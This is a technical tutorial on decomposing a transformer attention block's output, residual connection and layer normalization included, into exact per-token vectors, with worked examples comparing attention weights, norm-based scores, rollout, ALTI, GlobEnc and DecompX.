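# Splitting a transformer attention block's output into per-token contributions, with the residual connection and layer normalization included

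## The attention block and what counts as a token's contribution

A transformer is a neural network that represents a text as a sequence of vectors and updates them repeatedly, each time mixing information from other positions into each vector. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some variant of it. The mixing happens in the attention component, so researchers who want to know which words a model used have tended to start there, usually by plotting the attention weights, the numbers that control the mixing.

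Attention weights leave out much of the computation. After attention, a residual connection adds each position's incoming vector to the result, and layer normalization rescales the sum. These three steps together form the attention block. One can write the block's output at any position as a sum of vectors, one for each input token, and then measure how much each vector matters. Most of the early experiments used BERT, a model Google released in 2018, so we begin with BERT's version of the block.

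### Tokens, vectors and layers

A token is a word or a piece of one. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces, plus a special classification token that opens every input and a special separator token that marks the boundary between sentences. For each token, the model looks up a learned vector, then adds a vector for the token's position and another for the sentence it belongs to. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two main versions, these vectors have 768 coordinates and pass through 12 layers, each of which takes in and puts out one vector per token. BERT learned by filling in masked words, so every position can use the words on both sides of it. Models that generate text from left to right restrict each position to itself and the tokens before it.

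A layer consists of the attention block followed by a feed-forward network, which has its own residual connection and layer normalization. The feed-forward network (two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them) works on each position separately, so only attention moves information between tokens within a layer.

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the vectors that enter a layer, each a row of $d$ numbers. The index $i$ always marks the output position, and $j$ marks a token that feeds into that output. The notation largely follows *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021).

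### The block, step by step

Each layer of BERT-base has $H = 12$ attention heads, which run the same computation side by side with different learned matrices. Head $h$ turns $x_i$ into a query and every $x_j$ into a key, both of $d_h = 64$ coordinates. The dot product of a query and a key gives a raw matching score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha^{h}_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q^h_i \cdot k^h_j/\sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{n}\exp\left(q^h_i \cdot k^h_m/\sqrt{d_h}\right)}, \qquad q^h_i = x_i W^h_Q + b^h_Q, \quad k^h_j = x_j W^h_K + b^h_K .$$

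The weights are positive, and their sum over $j$ is one. The square root is there to help training. The dot product of two random vectors grows with their number of coordinates, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large products would push the softmax into a region where the gradient nearly vanishes.

The weights multiply a transformed version of $x_j$. The head first maps $x_j$ down to a 64-coordinate value vector, and the output projection then maps that back up to 768 coordinates:

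$$f^h(x_j) = \left(x_j W^h_V + b^h_V\right) W^h_O .$$

In the original description the heads' results sit end to end in one long vector, which a single large matrix then multiplies. Cutting that matrix into $H$ strips, one per head, gives the same result as a sum over heads. The attention's output at position $i$ is

$$a_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha^h_{i,j}\, f^h(x_j) + b_O ,$$

where $b_O$ is a learned bias that belongs to no token in particular. With the sum over tokens on the outside, the inner sum over heads collects everything that reaches position $i$ from token $j$ through the attention.

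The residual connection adds the incoming vector:

$$y_i = a_i + x_i .$$

Layer normalization finishes the block:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \mathrm{LN}(y_i) = \frac{y_i - m(y_i)}{s(y_i)} \odot \gamma + \beta .$$

Here $m(y_i)$ and $s(y_i)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of $y_i$. The symbol $\odot$ is coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, $\gamma$ is the learned gain and $\beta$ is a learned bias. For example, the vector $(4, 2, 0)$ has mean 2 and standard deviation 1.63, so it becomes $(1.22, 0, -1.22)$ before the gain and bias are applied. Ba, Kiros and Hinton introduced the operation in *Layer Normalization* (2016).

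This design is called post-norm because the normalization comes after the residual addition. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that later models mostly normalize before each block instead (pre-norm).

### Why an attention weight is not yet a contribution

Suppose a single head gives token 1 a weight of 0.9 and token 2 a weight of 0.1, while the transformed vectors are $f(x_1) = (0.1, 0)$ and $f(x_2) = (0, 2)$. The weighted vectors are then $(0.09, 0)$ and $(0, 0.2)$. Token 2 has a tenth of the attention, but its weighted vector is more than twice as long as token 1's.

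In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the product $\alpha^h_{i,j} f^h(x_j)$ instead of the weight $\alpha^h_{i,j}$ alone. Their score is the Euclidean length $\|\alpha^h_{i,j} f^h(x_j)\|$ for one head and $\|\sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j} f^h(x_j)\|$ for all heads together.

In BERT-base, the change mattered most for the separator token. Earlier work had found that this token receives very large attention weights, and that altering those weights does not affect BERT's predictions of masked words, which is odd if weight means importance. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's transformed vectors tend to be short where its weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the weighted vectors stay short. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was close to zero. The weighted vectors' lengths were also better for matching German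 words to English words in a translation model, where the best layer's error rate was 25.0, compared with 29.8 for raw weights.

The same pattern appears in models other than BERT. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, examined five open-weight models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. In such models the first token of a text often draws a disproportionate share of the attention, and they found that its value vector was 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the same head. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, compared ways of ranking tokens by importance. In four decoder models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they set the value vectors of top-ranked tokens to zero, layer by layer, and measured how much worse the model then predicted text. Raw attention weights identified the important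 tokens least reliably. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector helped, and taking the vector's direction into account helped further. The main comparison leaves intact the first token and others that draw similarly heavy attention, because deleting them does outsized damage regardless of their meaning, so it covers only the more ordinary tokens.

Even a perfect account of the attention would leave out the residual connection, which adds a token's incoming vector to the attention output. Suppose the two products above belong to position 1, whose incoming vector is $x_1 = (3, 1)$. With the bias left out, the residual addition gives $y_1 = (3.09, 1.2)$, which is nearly all $x_1$, and none of the attention weights reflects this. A token's own vector reaches its output both through the attention, with weight $\alpha_{i,i}$, and unchanged through the residual connection, but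 the diagonal of an attention map covers only the route through the attention. The numbers here are invented, but Kobayashi and colleagues found in 2021 that the residual connection does carry most of the output in BERT. Layer normalization then changes the balance again, since its gain stretches some coordinates and shrinks others.

### Splitting the output and scoring the parts

The phrase "how much a token contributed" runs together two tasks that are better kept apart. One is to split the output into vectors, so that

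$$\tilde{x}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} t_{i,j} + \text{a constant vector},$$

where $t_{i,j}$, the token vector, is the part of the output at position $i$ that belongs to token $j$. The other is to turn each token vector into a number $c_{i,j}$, its score.

The split has a right answer in at least one sense: anyone can add up the vectors and see whether they give the block's output. For the whole block they do, exactly, once the normalization's standard deviation counts as a given number. Nothing comparable checks a score. A vector of 768 coordinates has no single size-of-contribution waiting to be read off, and the reasonable candidates disagree whenever token vectors point in different directions. Three made-up token vectors that sum to $(1, 1)$ are enough to show it:

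| Token vector | Length | Distance to the sum | Share along the sum's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| (−2, 0) | 2.0 | 3.2 | −1.0 |
| (0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

By length, the vector $(3, 0)$ matters most and $(0, 1)$ least. By closeness to the sum, $(0, 1)$ ranks first. The last column takes each vector's dot product with the sum and divides it by the sum's squared length. These shares add up to one, and the share for $(-2, 0)$ is negative because that vector points partly opposite the sum. A vector's length is exactly how far the output would move if that vector were removed and the others stayed fixed, but it doesn't show that $(3, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$ mostly cancel.

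The published measures map onto this fairly directly. Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) gave the split for the whole attention block and scored each contribution by its length. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) used the same split but scored contributions by their closeness to the output, a method they called ALTI. *GlobEnc*, by Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), keeps length as the score and extends the split through the layer's second normalization. Cunningham and Muça Cirone use the projection in the last column and apply it to the attention's output without the residual connection. When two of these measures rank tokens differently, it is often because they score contributions differently, which more careful algebra can't resolve.

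### Attention rollout

Everything so far concerns a single layer. From the second layer on, each incoming vector already mixes information from several tokens, so a high score for "token 5" in layer 8 is a score for the vector at position 5, whose content may by then have come largely from other tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout as a way to trace scores back to the original input.

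They start from the attention weights alone. Let $A$ be the $n \times n$ matrix of a layer's weights, averaged over heads, and let $X$ hold the incoming vectors as rows. If one ignores the value and output projections, the normalization and the feed-forward network, the layer computes $X + AX = (I + A)X$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and stands for the residual connection. Each row of $I + A$ sums to two. Halving restores a sum of one:

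$$\hat{A} = 0.5A + 0.5I .$$

Rollout then multiplies these matrices across layers, $R_L = \hat{A}_L \hat{A}_{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}_1$. Entry $(i, j)$ of the product is the sum of the weights of all paths from input token $j$ to position $i$ in layer $L$, where a path's weight is the product of the matrix entries along it.

Two tokens and two identical layers make a small example. Say both tokens give weight 0.6 to token 1 and 0.4 to token 2. Then $\hat{A}$ has rows $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(0.3, 0.7)$. Token 1 can reach its own position in the second layer by staying put twice, which gives $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, or by a detour through position 2, which gives $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$. The total is 0.70, and token 2 gets the remaining 0.30:

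$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.70 & 0.30 \\ 0.45 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Without the identity matrix both rows would read $(0.6, 0.4)$, and the two positions would look the same.

Abnar and Zuidema first tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out input words one at a time to see which ones the prediction depended on. At the last layer, the rank correlation with the blanking results was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. Raw attention in the first layer, where the vectors are not yet mixed, already reached 0.69. On a small BERT variant fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, they compared both methods with gradients instead, and rollout's advantage nearly disappeared, with correlations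 of 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. They caution that the method makes "many simplifying assumptions" and that in left-to-right models it will favour the earliest tokens, because more positions can attend to them.

The half-and-half split is probably the weakest of those assumptions. It follows from the derivation only if $AX$ and $X$ stand for vectors of comparable size, but the derivation drops the projections that determine the size of the attention's output. Kobayashi and colleagues objected in 2021 that the assumption came "without any justification". If the residual connection counted for 0.8 in the example and the attention for 0.2, token 2's share in the first row would fall from 0.30 to about 0.14.

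Researchers still use rollout, but they now state its scope more carefully. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, states that the rollout matrix gives no guarantees about the output projection, the feed-forward network or the normalization. Rola also notes that the vision model DINOv2 has learned multipliers on its branches, so the residual's weight in that model is not literally one half. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) likewise treats the rollout product as a description of propagation through attention, not as the exact evolution of the model's internal vectors.

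Any matrix of per-layer scores can replace the half-and-half matrix in the multiplication across layers. GlobEnc and ALTI both multiply their own score matrices this way, and neither adds an identity matrix because the scores already account for the residual connection.

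## Writing the block's output as an exact sum over tokens

GlobEnc and ALTI both build their score matrices from the token vectors $t_{i,j}$, which follow from the block's formulas and one decision about how to handle the normalization. The attention and the residual connection are easy to split by token, since one can multiply or add the parts of a sum one at a time. Layer normalization is harder because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on all the parts together.

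### What each token adds before normalization

The attention's output, $a_i = \sum_j \sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j} f^h(x_j) + b_O$, is already a sum over tokens. The model computes it in a different order. Each head adds up its weighted value vectors and applies its output projection $W^h_O$ to the total, and then the model sums over heads. Both orders give the same vector because matrix multiplication is linear, so $W^h_O$ can act on each value vector separately, and because the two finite sums can be swapped.

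Kobayashi and colleagues made this rearrangement in 2020 to extend their measure from one head to a whole layer. The heads' weights can't be averaged first, as rollout does, because each head has its own $f^h$. Two heads may both give token $j$ a weight of 0.5 but produce vectors that point in opposite directions, so much of their contribution cancels.

The residual connection adds $x_i$, and this vector goes to token $i$ itself. Write $u_{i,j}$ for everything that token $j$ adds at position $i$ before the normalization:

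$$u_{i,j} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha^h_{i,j}\, f^h(x_j) + \mathbf{1}[i=j]\, x_i , \qquad y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} u_{i,j} + b_O .$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[i=j]$ equals one when $i$ and $j$ are the same position and zero otherwise.

In BERT, the residual clearly belongs in token $i$'s contribution, because position $i$ is also one of the positions that the attention mixes. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, applied the same algebra to translation models, where this doesn't always hold. The decoder layers in these models contain a second attention block, in which the attended vectors come from the source sentence while the residual carries the translation produced so far. The paper gives the residual its own term, so a source sentence of $J$ tokens yields $J + 1$ vectors.

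### Splitting layer normalization

One might try to normalize each $u_{i,j}$ separately and add up the results. This fails, because the standard deviation of a sum is not in general the sum of the standard deviations. The mean is better behaved, since the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means. Kobayashi and colleagues used this difference in 2021. They centred each part by its own mean but divided every part by the standard deviation of the whole sum:

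$$g_{y_i}(u) = \frac{u - m(u)}{s(y_i)} \odot \gamma .$$

Leaving $b_O$ aside for the moment, so that $y_i = \sum_j u_{i,j}$, the derivation takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{LN}(y_i) &= \frac{\sum_j u_{i,j} - m\!\left(\sum_j u_{i,j}\right)}{s(y_i)} \odot \gamma + \beta \\
&= \frac{\sum_j \left(u_{i,j} - m(u_{i,j})\right)}{s(y_i)} \odot \gamma + \beta \\
&= \sum_j g_{y_i}(u_{i,j}) + \beta .
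\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses the fact that means add. The third works because dividing by one shared number and multiplying by one shared gain both distribute over a sum. Each term of the last sum is a token vector:

$$t_{i,j} = g_{y_i}(u_{i,j}) = \frac{u_{i,j} - m(u_{i,j})}{s(y_i)} \odot \gamma .$$

Implementations add a small constant to the variance before taking the square root, to prevent division by zero. The constant only changes the shared divisor, so the sum stays exact.

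The term $t_{i,j}$ is also exactly the amount by which the block's output drops if we subtract $u_{i,j}$ from $y_i$ and keep the divisor at its old value. Recomputing the divisor would give a different output, because $s(y_i)$ depends on every token.

Papers differ on whether to call the split exact. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates a normalized vector into a part from the token's embedding and a part from its position, but calls the separation approximate because the standard deviation depends on both. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) treats the standard deviation as a constant and points out that this doesn't change the computed result. The two descriptions are compatible because the vectors add up exactly to the output for the text the model has just processed, but they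 are not independent of one another.

Neither of those works splits by token, and the derivation doesn't require it. The derivation works for any way of writing $y_i$ as a sum, including one with a vector for each head and token. For a text of 128 tokens, BERT-base's 12 heads give $128 \times 12 = 1{,}536$ such vectors at each position, plus one for the residual. Each token's vector is a sum of these smaller vectors.

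### A worked example

This example splits the block's output at position 1, for a text of three tokens and a model whose vectors have four coordinates. The gain is 1 in every coordinate and the biases are zero. Token 1 adds $(3, 1, -1, -1)$ through the residual connection and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$ through its attention to itself, so $u_{1,1} = (3, 2, 0, -1)$. The other two tokens contribute only through attention.

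| | Before normalization | Mean | After centring | Divided by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | (3, 2, 0, −1) | 1 | (2, 1, −1, −2) | (1, 0.5, −0.5, −1) |
| Token 2 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) |
| Token 3 | (0, 1, 1, 2) | 1 | (−1, 0, 0, 1) | (−0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) |
| Sum | (4, 4, 0, 0) | 2 | (2, 2, −2, −2) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

The divisor is the standard deviation of $(4, 4, 0, 0)$ in the bottom row. It equals 2 because every coordinate lies 2 away from the mean. The token vectors in the last column add up to $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, the same result as normalizing $(4, 4, 0, 0)$ directly.

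If each token's part had been divided by its own standard deviation (about 1.58, 1 and 0.71), the sum would have been roughly $(0.85, 1.63, -1.63, -0.85)$. The three parts would also have had the same length, because with a gain of 1, normalizing any vector whose coordinates are not all equal gives it a length of $\sqrt{d}$, here 2.

The same rule splits token 1's vector further. Its residual part becomes $(1.25, 0.25, -0.75, -0.75)$ and its attention part $(-0.25, 0.25, 0.25, -0.25)$. The residual part alone has a length of 1.66, and their sum has a length of 1.58. The token's attention to itself slightly shortens its vector because the two parts point partly in opposite directions.

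A gain other than 1 would rescale the token vectors coordinate by coordinate. If the gain were 3 in the last coordinate and 1 elsewhere, token 2's vector would become $(0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -1.5)$ and token 3's $(-0.5, 0, 0, 1.5)$. Token 3's vector would then be 91% as long as token 2's, up from 71%, even though the attention was unchanged. The example keeps the gain at 1 to make the effects of centring and scaling easy to follow.

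### The same split as a matrix

ALTI states the normalization step as a matrix multiplication. Let $\mathbf{1}$ be a row of $d$ ones. Subtracting the mean from a vector $u$ means subtracting $m(u)\mathbf{1}$, and

$$m(u)\,\mathbf{1} = \left(\tfrac{1}{d}\, u\, \mathbf{1}^{\top}\right)\mathbf{1} = u\left(\tfrac{1}{d}\,\mathbf{1}^{\top}\mathbf{1}\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}^{\top}\mathbf{1}$ is a $d \times d$ matrix filled with ones. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) spells out these steps. Centring is therefore multiplication by a fixed matrix $C$, and the gain is multiplication by a diagonal one:

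$$t_{i,j} = \frac{1}{s(y_i)}\, u_{i,j}\, C\, \mathrm{diag}(\gamma), \qquad C = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\,\mathbf{1}^{\top}\mathbf{1} .$$

ALTI uses column vectors, so its matrices stand to the left of the vector and in the opposite order. With four coordinates, $C$ has 0.75 on the diagonal and −0.25 everywhere else. The first coordinate of token 3 in the example is then $0.75 \times 0 - 0.25 \times (1 + 1 + 2) = -1$, and dividing by 2 gives −0.5, as in the table.

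Geometrically, $C$ removes whatever part of a vector points along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ and leaves the rest alone. The matrix form also shows how little of the block is nonlinear once the model has processed a text. Setting the biases aside, one can collect everything that happens to $x_j$ on its way to position $i$ in a single matrix:

$$t_{i,j} = x_j M_{i,j}, \qquad M_{i,j} = \frac{1}{s(y_i)}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha^h_{i,j} W^h_V W^h_O + \mathbf{1}[i=j]\, I\right) C\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma) .$$

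The text affects $M_{i,j}$ only through the attention weights and the divisor. The other factors are fixed after training, so a program can multiply $W^h_V$, $W^h_O$, $C$ and the gain together once per head and reuse the product for every text.

Computing the token vectors takes a single forward pass and no gradients. In tests for GlobEnc on 256 film-review sentences, Modarressi and colleagues computed the score maps for all the attention-based and length-based methods they compared in 5 seconds, while a gradient-based method for the same kind of token-to-token map took about two hours. Memory can be more limiting than time. A text of 128 tokens has $128^2$ token vectors per layer, or about 12.6 million numbers in BERT-base, although one can reduce each vector to a score and discard it.

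### Where the biases go

The value bias $b^h_V$ sits inside $f^h(x_j)$, so it already has a place in the sum. Token $j$ receives the share $\alpha^h_{i,j}\, b^h_V W^h_O$ from head $h$. Because a head's attention weights sum to one, these shares add up to a vector that doesn't depend on the weights at all:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha^h_{i,j}\, b^h_V W^h_O = b^h_V W^h_O .$$

A token that receives 90% of a head's attention is also assigned 90% of that head's value bias, whatever the token is. The attention weights determine how this bias vector is divided among the tokens but don't change the vector itself.

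The output-projection bias $b_O$ and the normalization bias $\beta$ have no such link to the tokens. The model adds each of them once per position. With $b_O$ restored, the full equation is

$$\tilde{x}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} t_{i,j} + e_i, \qquad e_i = \frac{b_O - m(b_O)}{s(y_i)} \odot \gamma + \beta .$$

The leftover $e_i$ is constant in the sense that it belongs to no token. It still varies slightly with position, because $b_O$ is also divided by $s(y_i)$. The equation is exact only if $s(y_i)$ is computed from the complete $y_i$, including $b_O$.

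In 2020 Kobayashi and colleagues dropped $b_O$, arguing that a fixed vector is irrelevant to the interaction between tokens. Their 2021 formulas for the whole block omit both $b_O$ and $\beta$, as does GlobEnc. This doesn't affect length scores, because these terms aren't part of any token vector. But they are needed to check the sum against the model's actual output, or to score a token vector by its closeness to that output, as ALTI does.

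The value bias is harder to place, because it is reasonable either to keep it inside $f^h$ or to separate it. Keeping it inside treats the transformation of each token as one unit. Kobayashi and colleagues noted in 2020 that appending a coordinate of 1 to every vector makes this transformation, bias included, a linear map. But the bias carries no information about the token that receives it. A later paper from the same group, *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023), moves it out of $f^h$ and combines it with the output-projection bias in a single constant, $b_V W_O + b_O$.

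The choice could matter for BERT's separator token, which often draws a large share of the attention and so a large share of the bias. Its transformed vectors were found to be short when $f^h$ included the bias. This may be because the bias and the rest of the transformation are both short, or because they nearly cancel. If they nearly cancel, moving the bias out would make the separator's token vector longer. Some implementations have no value bias, so the choice doesn't affect them.

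Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, give some idea of how large the biases can be. They split BERT-base's vectors by component instead of by token, with one term each for the input embedding, the attention, the feed-forward networks and all the biases. They described the bias term as a side effect of the architecture and didn't expect it to be meaningful. Measured along the direction of the whole vector, it made up as much as 23% of the model's output, and at layer 11 it was the largest of the four. The term accumulates over all the layers and includes the feed-forward biases, so 23% is not an estimate for a single attention block. Still, leaving out a term that large could make any reconstruction of the output inaccurate. With the biases included, the sum of the four terms matched the model's actual vectors to within $10^{-7}$.

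*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) instead divides all the biases among the tokens, because without them the token vectors can't reproduce the model's internal vectors. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023) uses the same shared divisor for models that generate text from left to right, but collects the biases in a separate term.

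| | Value bias | Output-projection bias | Normalization bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobayashi and colleagues, 2021 | With the tokens, by attention weight | Left out | Left out |
| GlobEnc | With the tokens, by attention weight | Left out | Left out |
| Ferrando and colleagues, translation | Omitted from the formulas for simplicity | In the leftover term | In the leftover term |
| Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023 | In the leftover term | In the leftover term | In the leftover term |
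| DecompX | Divided among the tokens | Divided among the tokens | Divided among the tokens |

### Why each token loses its own mean

The biases are not the only place where an exact sum leaves room for choice. Mickus and colleagues also put the means that layer normalization subtracts into their bias term, instead of taking each mean out of the part it came from. Applied to the worked example, that convention divides the three parts by 2 and doesn't centre them:

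$$(1.5, 1, 0, -0.5) + (0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5) + (0, 0.5, 0.5, 1) - (1, 1, 1, 1) = (1, 1, -1, -1) .$$

This is just as exact as the sum in the table, but it changes how the tokens rank by vector length. Token 2's vector has a length of 1.00 under both conventions. Token 3's has a length of 0.71 when centred and 1.22 when not, so token 3 ranks below token 2 with centring and above it without. Many sets of vectors add up to the right output, so checking the sum does not single out one of them.

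For scoring tokens, Kobayashi and colleagues' version is better justified. Token 3's part before normalization is $(0, 1, 1, 2)$, which is $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ plus $(-1, 0, 0, 1)$. Normalization removes the $(1, 1, 1, 1)$. If token 3 had added $(10, 11, 11, 12)$ instead, the divisor, the block's output and token 3's centred vector would all have stayed the same. Its uncentred vector would have grown to $(5, 5.5, 5.5, 6)$, with a length of about 11, and the leftover term would have cancelled the increase. A score based on the length of uncentred vectors would therefore count something that never reaches the output. Mickus and colleagues weren't ranking tokens, so this problem doesn't affect their main results.

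## What the sum holds fixed: attention weights and the normalization's scale

Removing a token from the text generally changes the block's output by something other than that token's vector, even though the token vectors add up exactly to the output. The formula for $t_{i,j}$ contains the attention weights and the standard deviation $s(y_i)$, which both depend on every token in the text. The sum uses their values from the model's run on the full text, and removing a token would change those values.

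### Three ways to take out token 3

In the worked example, the three tokens add $(3, 2, 0, -1)$, $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 2)$ before normalization, and the normalized output is $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. Token 3's contribution to the normalized output is $(-0.5, 0, 0, 0.5)$. Subtracting it from the output gives $(1.5, 1, -1, -1.5)$.

Suppose instead that we remove token 3 before normalization and leave the other two parts alone. They add up to $(4, 3, -1, -2)$, which has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.55, so the output becomes $(1.18, 0.78, -0.78, -1.18)$. The standard deviation was 2 before the removal because token 3's part partly cancelled the others. The second coordinate of the output falls from 1 to 0.78, even though token 3's vector has a zero there. The block could not have produced $(1.5, 1, -1, -1.5)$, because with a gain of 1 every normalized vector here has a length of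 2, and this one has a length of 2.55.

This still leaves the attention weights at their old values. Suppose the block has a single head, which gave the tokens weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Removing token 3 from the softmax doubles the other two weights, and so doubles what those tokens add through attention. Token 1's attention part becomes $(0, 2, 2, 0)$ and token 2's becomes $(2, 2, -2, -2)$, while the residual part stays at $(3, 1, -1, -1)$. The total is now $(5, 5, -1, -3)$.

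| Recomputed after the removal | Output | Distance from the original output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1.5, 1, −1, −1.5) | 0.71 |
| Standard deviation | (1.18, 0.78, −0.78, −1.18) | 0.39 |
| Standard deviation and attention weights | (0.98, 0.98, −0.70, −1.26) | 0.40 |

The first distance, token 3's length score, is almost twice each of the other two. The last two are nearly equal by coincidence, since the output moves in different directions in the two cases.

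The choice also matters in trained models. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) looks at how many tokens a model's attention must keep to preserve its performance. Let $M$ be the share of a head's attention that goes to the kept tokens, and let $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ be the weighted mean value vectors of the kept and dropped tokens. The head's full output is $M\mu_S + (1-M)\mu_T$. Dropping tokens without rescaling the remaining weights causes an error of $(1-M)\mu_T$. With rescaling, the error is $(1-M)(\mu_T - \mu_S)$, which is small when the two means are close. Rescaling can substantially reduce the number of tokens needed, though the effect varies with the model and the tolerated loss.

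*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) compares recomputing the normalization's divisor with keeping the old one after setting selected coordinates (not whole tokens) to zero. In a 340-million-parameter model, keeping the old divisor raised the average score on four benchmarks from 4.49% to 15.23%. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, it lowered the average from 28.91% to 22.27%. A frozen scale can therefore make a deletion look either less or more damaging than it is, and it is hard to predict which.

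### What a token does through its key

A token can affect the output without adding much to it. If a token's transformed vector is zero in every head, its token vector and length score are zero at every other position. But if its key matches the query well, it still takes attention away from the other tokens, and removing it would enlarge their contributions. BERT's separator token is close to this case because it has large attention weights and short transformed vectors.

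The incoming vector $x_i$ also helps set every attention weight at position $i$ through the query, but the sum credits token $i$ only with what it adds through its own value vector and the residual connection.

*Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* describes a case that depends mostly on how the attention weights are chosen. The model matches one-dimensional images of two objects to captions that state which object is on the left. In a version reduced to one layer, one of the four heads attends mainly to the right-hand object, whichever object that is. The researchers split the scores that enter the softmax into terms for the tokens' content and position, and found that an interaction between the two made the scores rise steadily from left to right. When they removed this term, accuracy at telling left from right fell to near 50%, which is chance. Token vectors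 for this head would show that the right-hand object contributed a lot, but not that its position was the reason.

### The case for holding them fixed

The simplest defence of the sum is that it describes how the output was put together on this occasion, rather than what would change if a token were removed. Measuring the effect of removal requires choosing what takes the token's place, such as a zero vector, a mask token or a shorter text, and each choice gives a different result. The sum needs no such baseline. It also takes only one forward pass and, with the bias term, accounts for the entire output.

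Gradients might seem a natural alternative, because they let the weights and the scale respond. Kobayashi and colleagues rejected plain gradients because these measure how sensitive the output is to $x_j$ and ignore the size of $x_j$ itself. Multiplying the gradient by the input fixes that but runs into another problem, which Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out. They wanted scores that satisfy conservation, meaning that the scores going into each component of the network add up to the scores coming out. For layer normalization without gain and bias, gradient times input gives

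$$\sum_k R(y_k) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y)}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}(y)}\right) \sum_k R(\mathrm{LN}(y)_k),$$

where $R$ is the score of a coordinate and $\epsilon$ is the small constant in the divisor. With a variance of 4, as in the worked example, and $\epsilon = 0.00001$, about 0.00025% of the total survives. The reason is easy to see. Doubling $(4, 4, 0, 0)$ to $(8, 8, 0, 0)$ leaves the normalized vector unchanged, so the gradient along the vector's own direction is practically zero, and that is the direction gradient times input measures.

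Attention heads break conservation too, by an amount that depends on how the matching scores vary together with the token vectors. Treating the attention weights and the normalization's divisor as constants when computing the gradient restores conservation in both attention heads and layer normalization, with no extra running time. Ali and colleagues found that the resulting scores beat existing methods on most of their deletion tests.

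Like the token vectors, their method treats the attention weights and the normalization's scale as fixed. For a single block without biases, gradient times input is then the dot product of $t_{i,j}$ with the gradient at the block's output. Both methods therefore give no credit to the route through the query.

Convenience is therefore not the only reason for freezing. For the scores to add up to the output, the normalization has to be handled somehow, and treating its divisor as a constant is the simplest way. But the tests support the scores only as rankings of tokens, and scores that rank tokens well can still predict poorly what a particular deletion would do.

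### Letting the weights respond to small changes

Do and Thai (2026), in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*, measure what frozen weights leave out. They start from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in an incoming vector changes the output. For one head without biases, write $W = W_V W_O$ and $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}/\sqrt{d_h}$. Let $\mu_i$ be the attention-weighted mean of the incoming vectors and $\Sigma_i$ their attention-weighted covariance. In row notation, a small change $\delta$ to $x_j$ changes the head's output at position $i$ by

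$$\underbrace{\alpha_{i,j}\,\delta W}_{\text{value transport}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{1}[i=j]\,\delta W_{QK}\Sigma_i W}_{\text{query gating}} + \underbrace{\alpha_{i,j}\left(x_i W_{QK}\delta^{\top}\right)(x_j - \mu_i)W}_{\text{key gating}} .$$

Value transport is the change in the output with the attention weights held fixed. Its matrix $\alpha_{i,j}W$ is the same one that maps $x_j$ to its attention part in the sum. The sum leaves out the two gating terms, which describe how a change in the input redirects attention by altering either the query at position $i$ or token $j$'s key.

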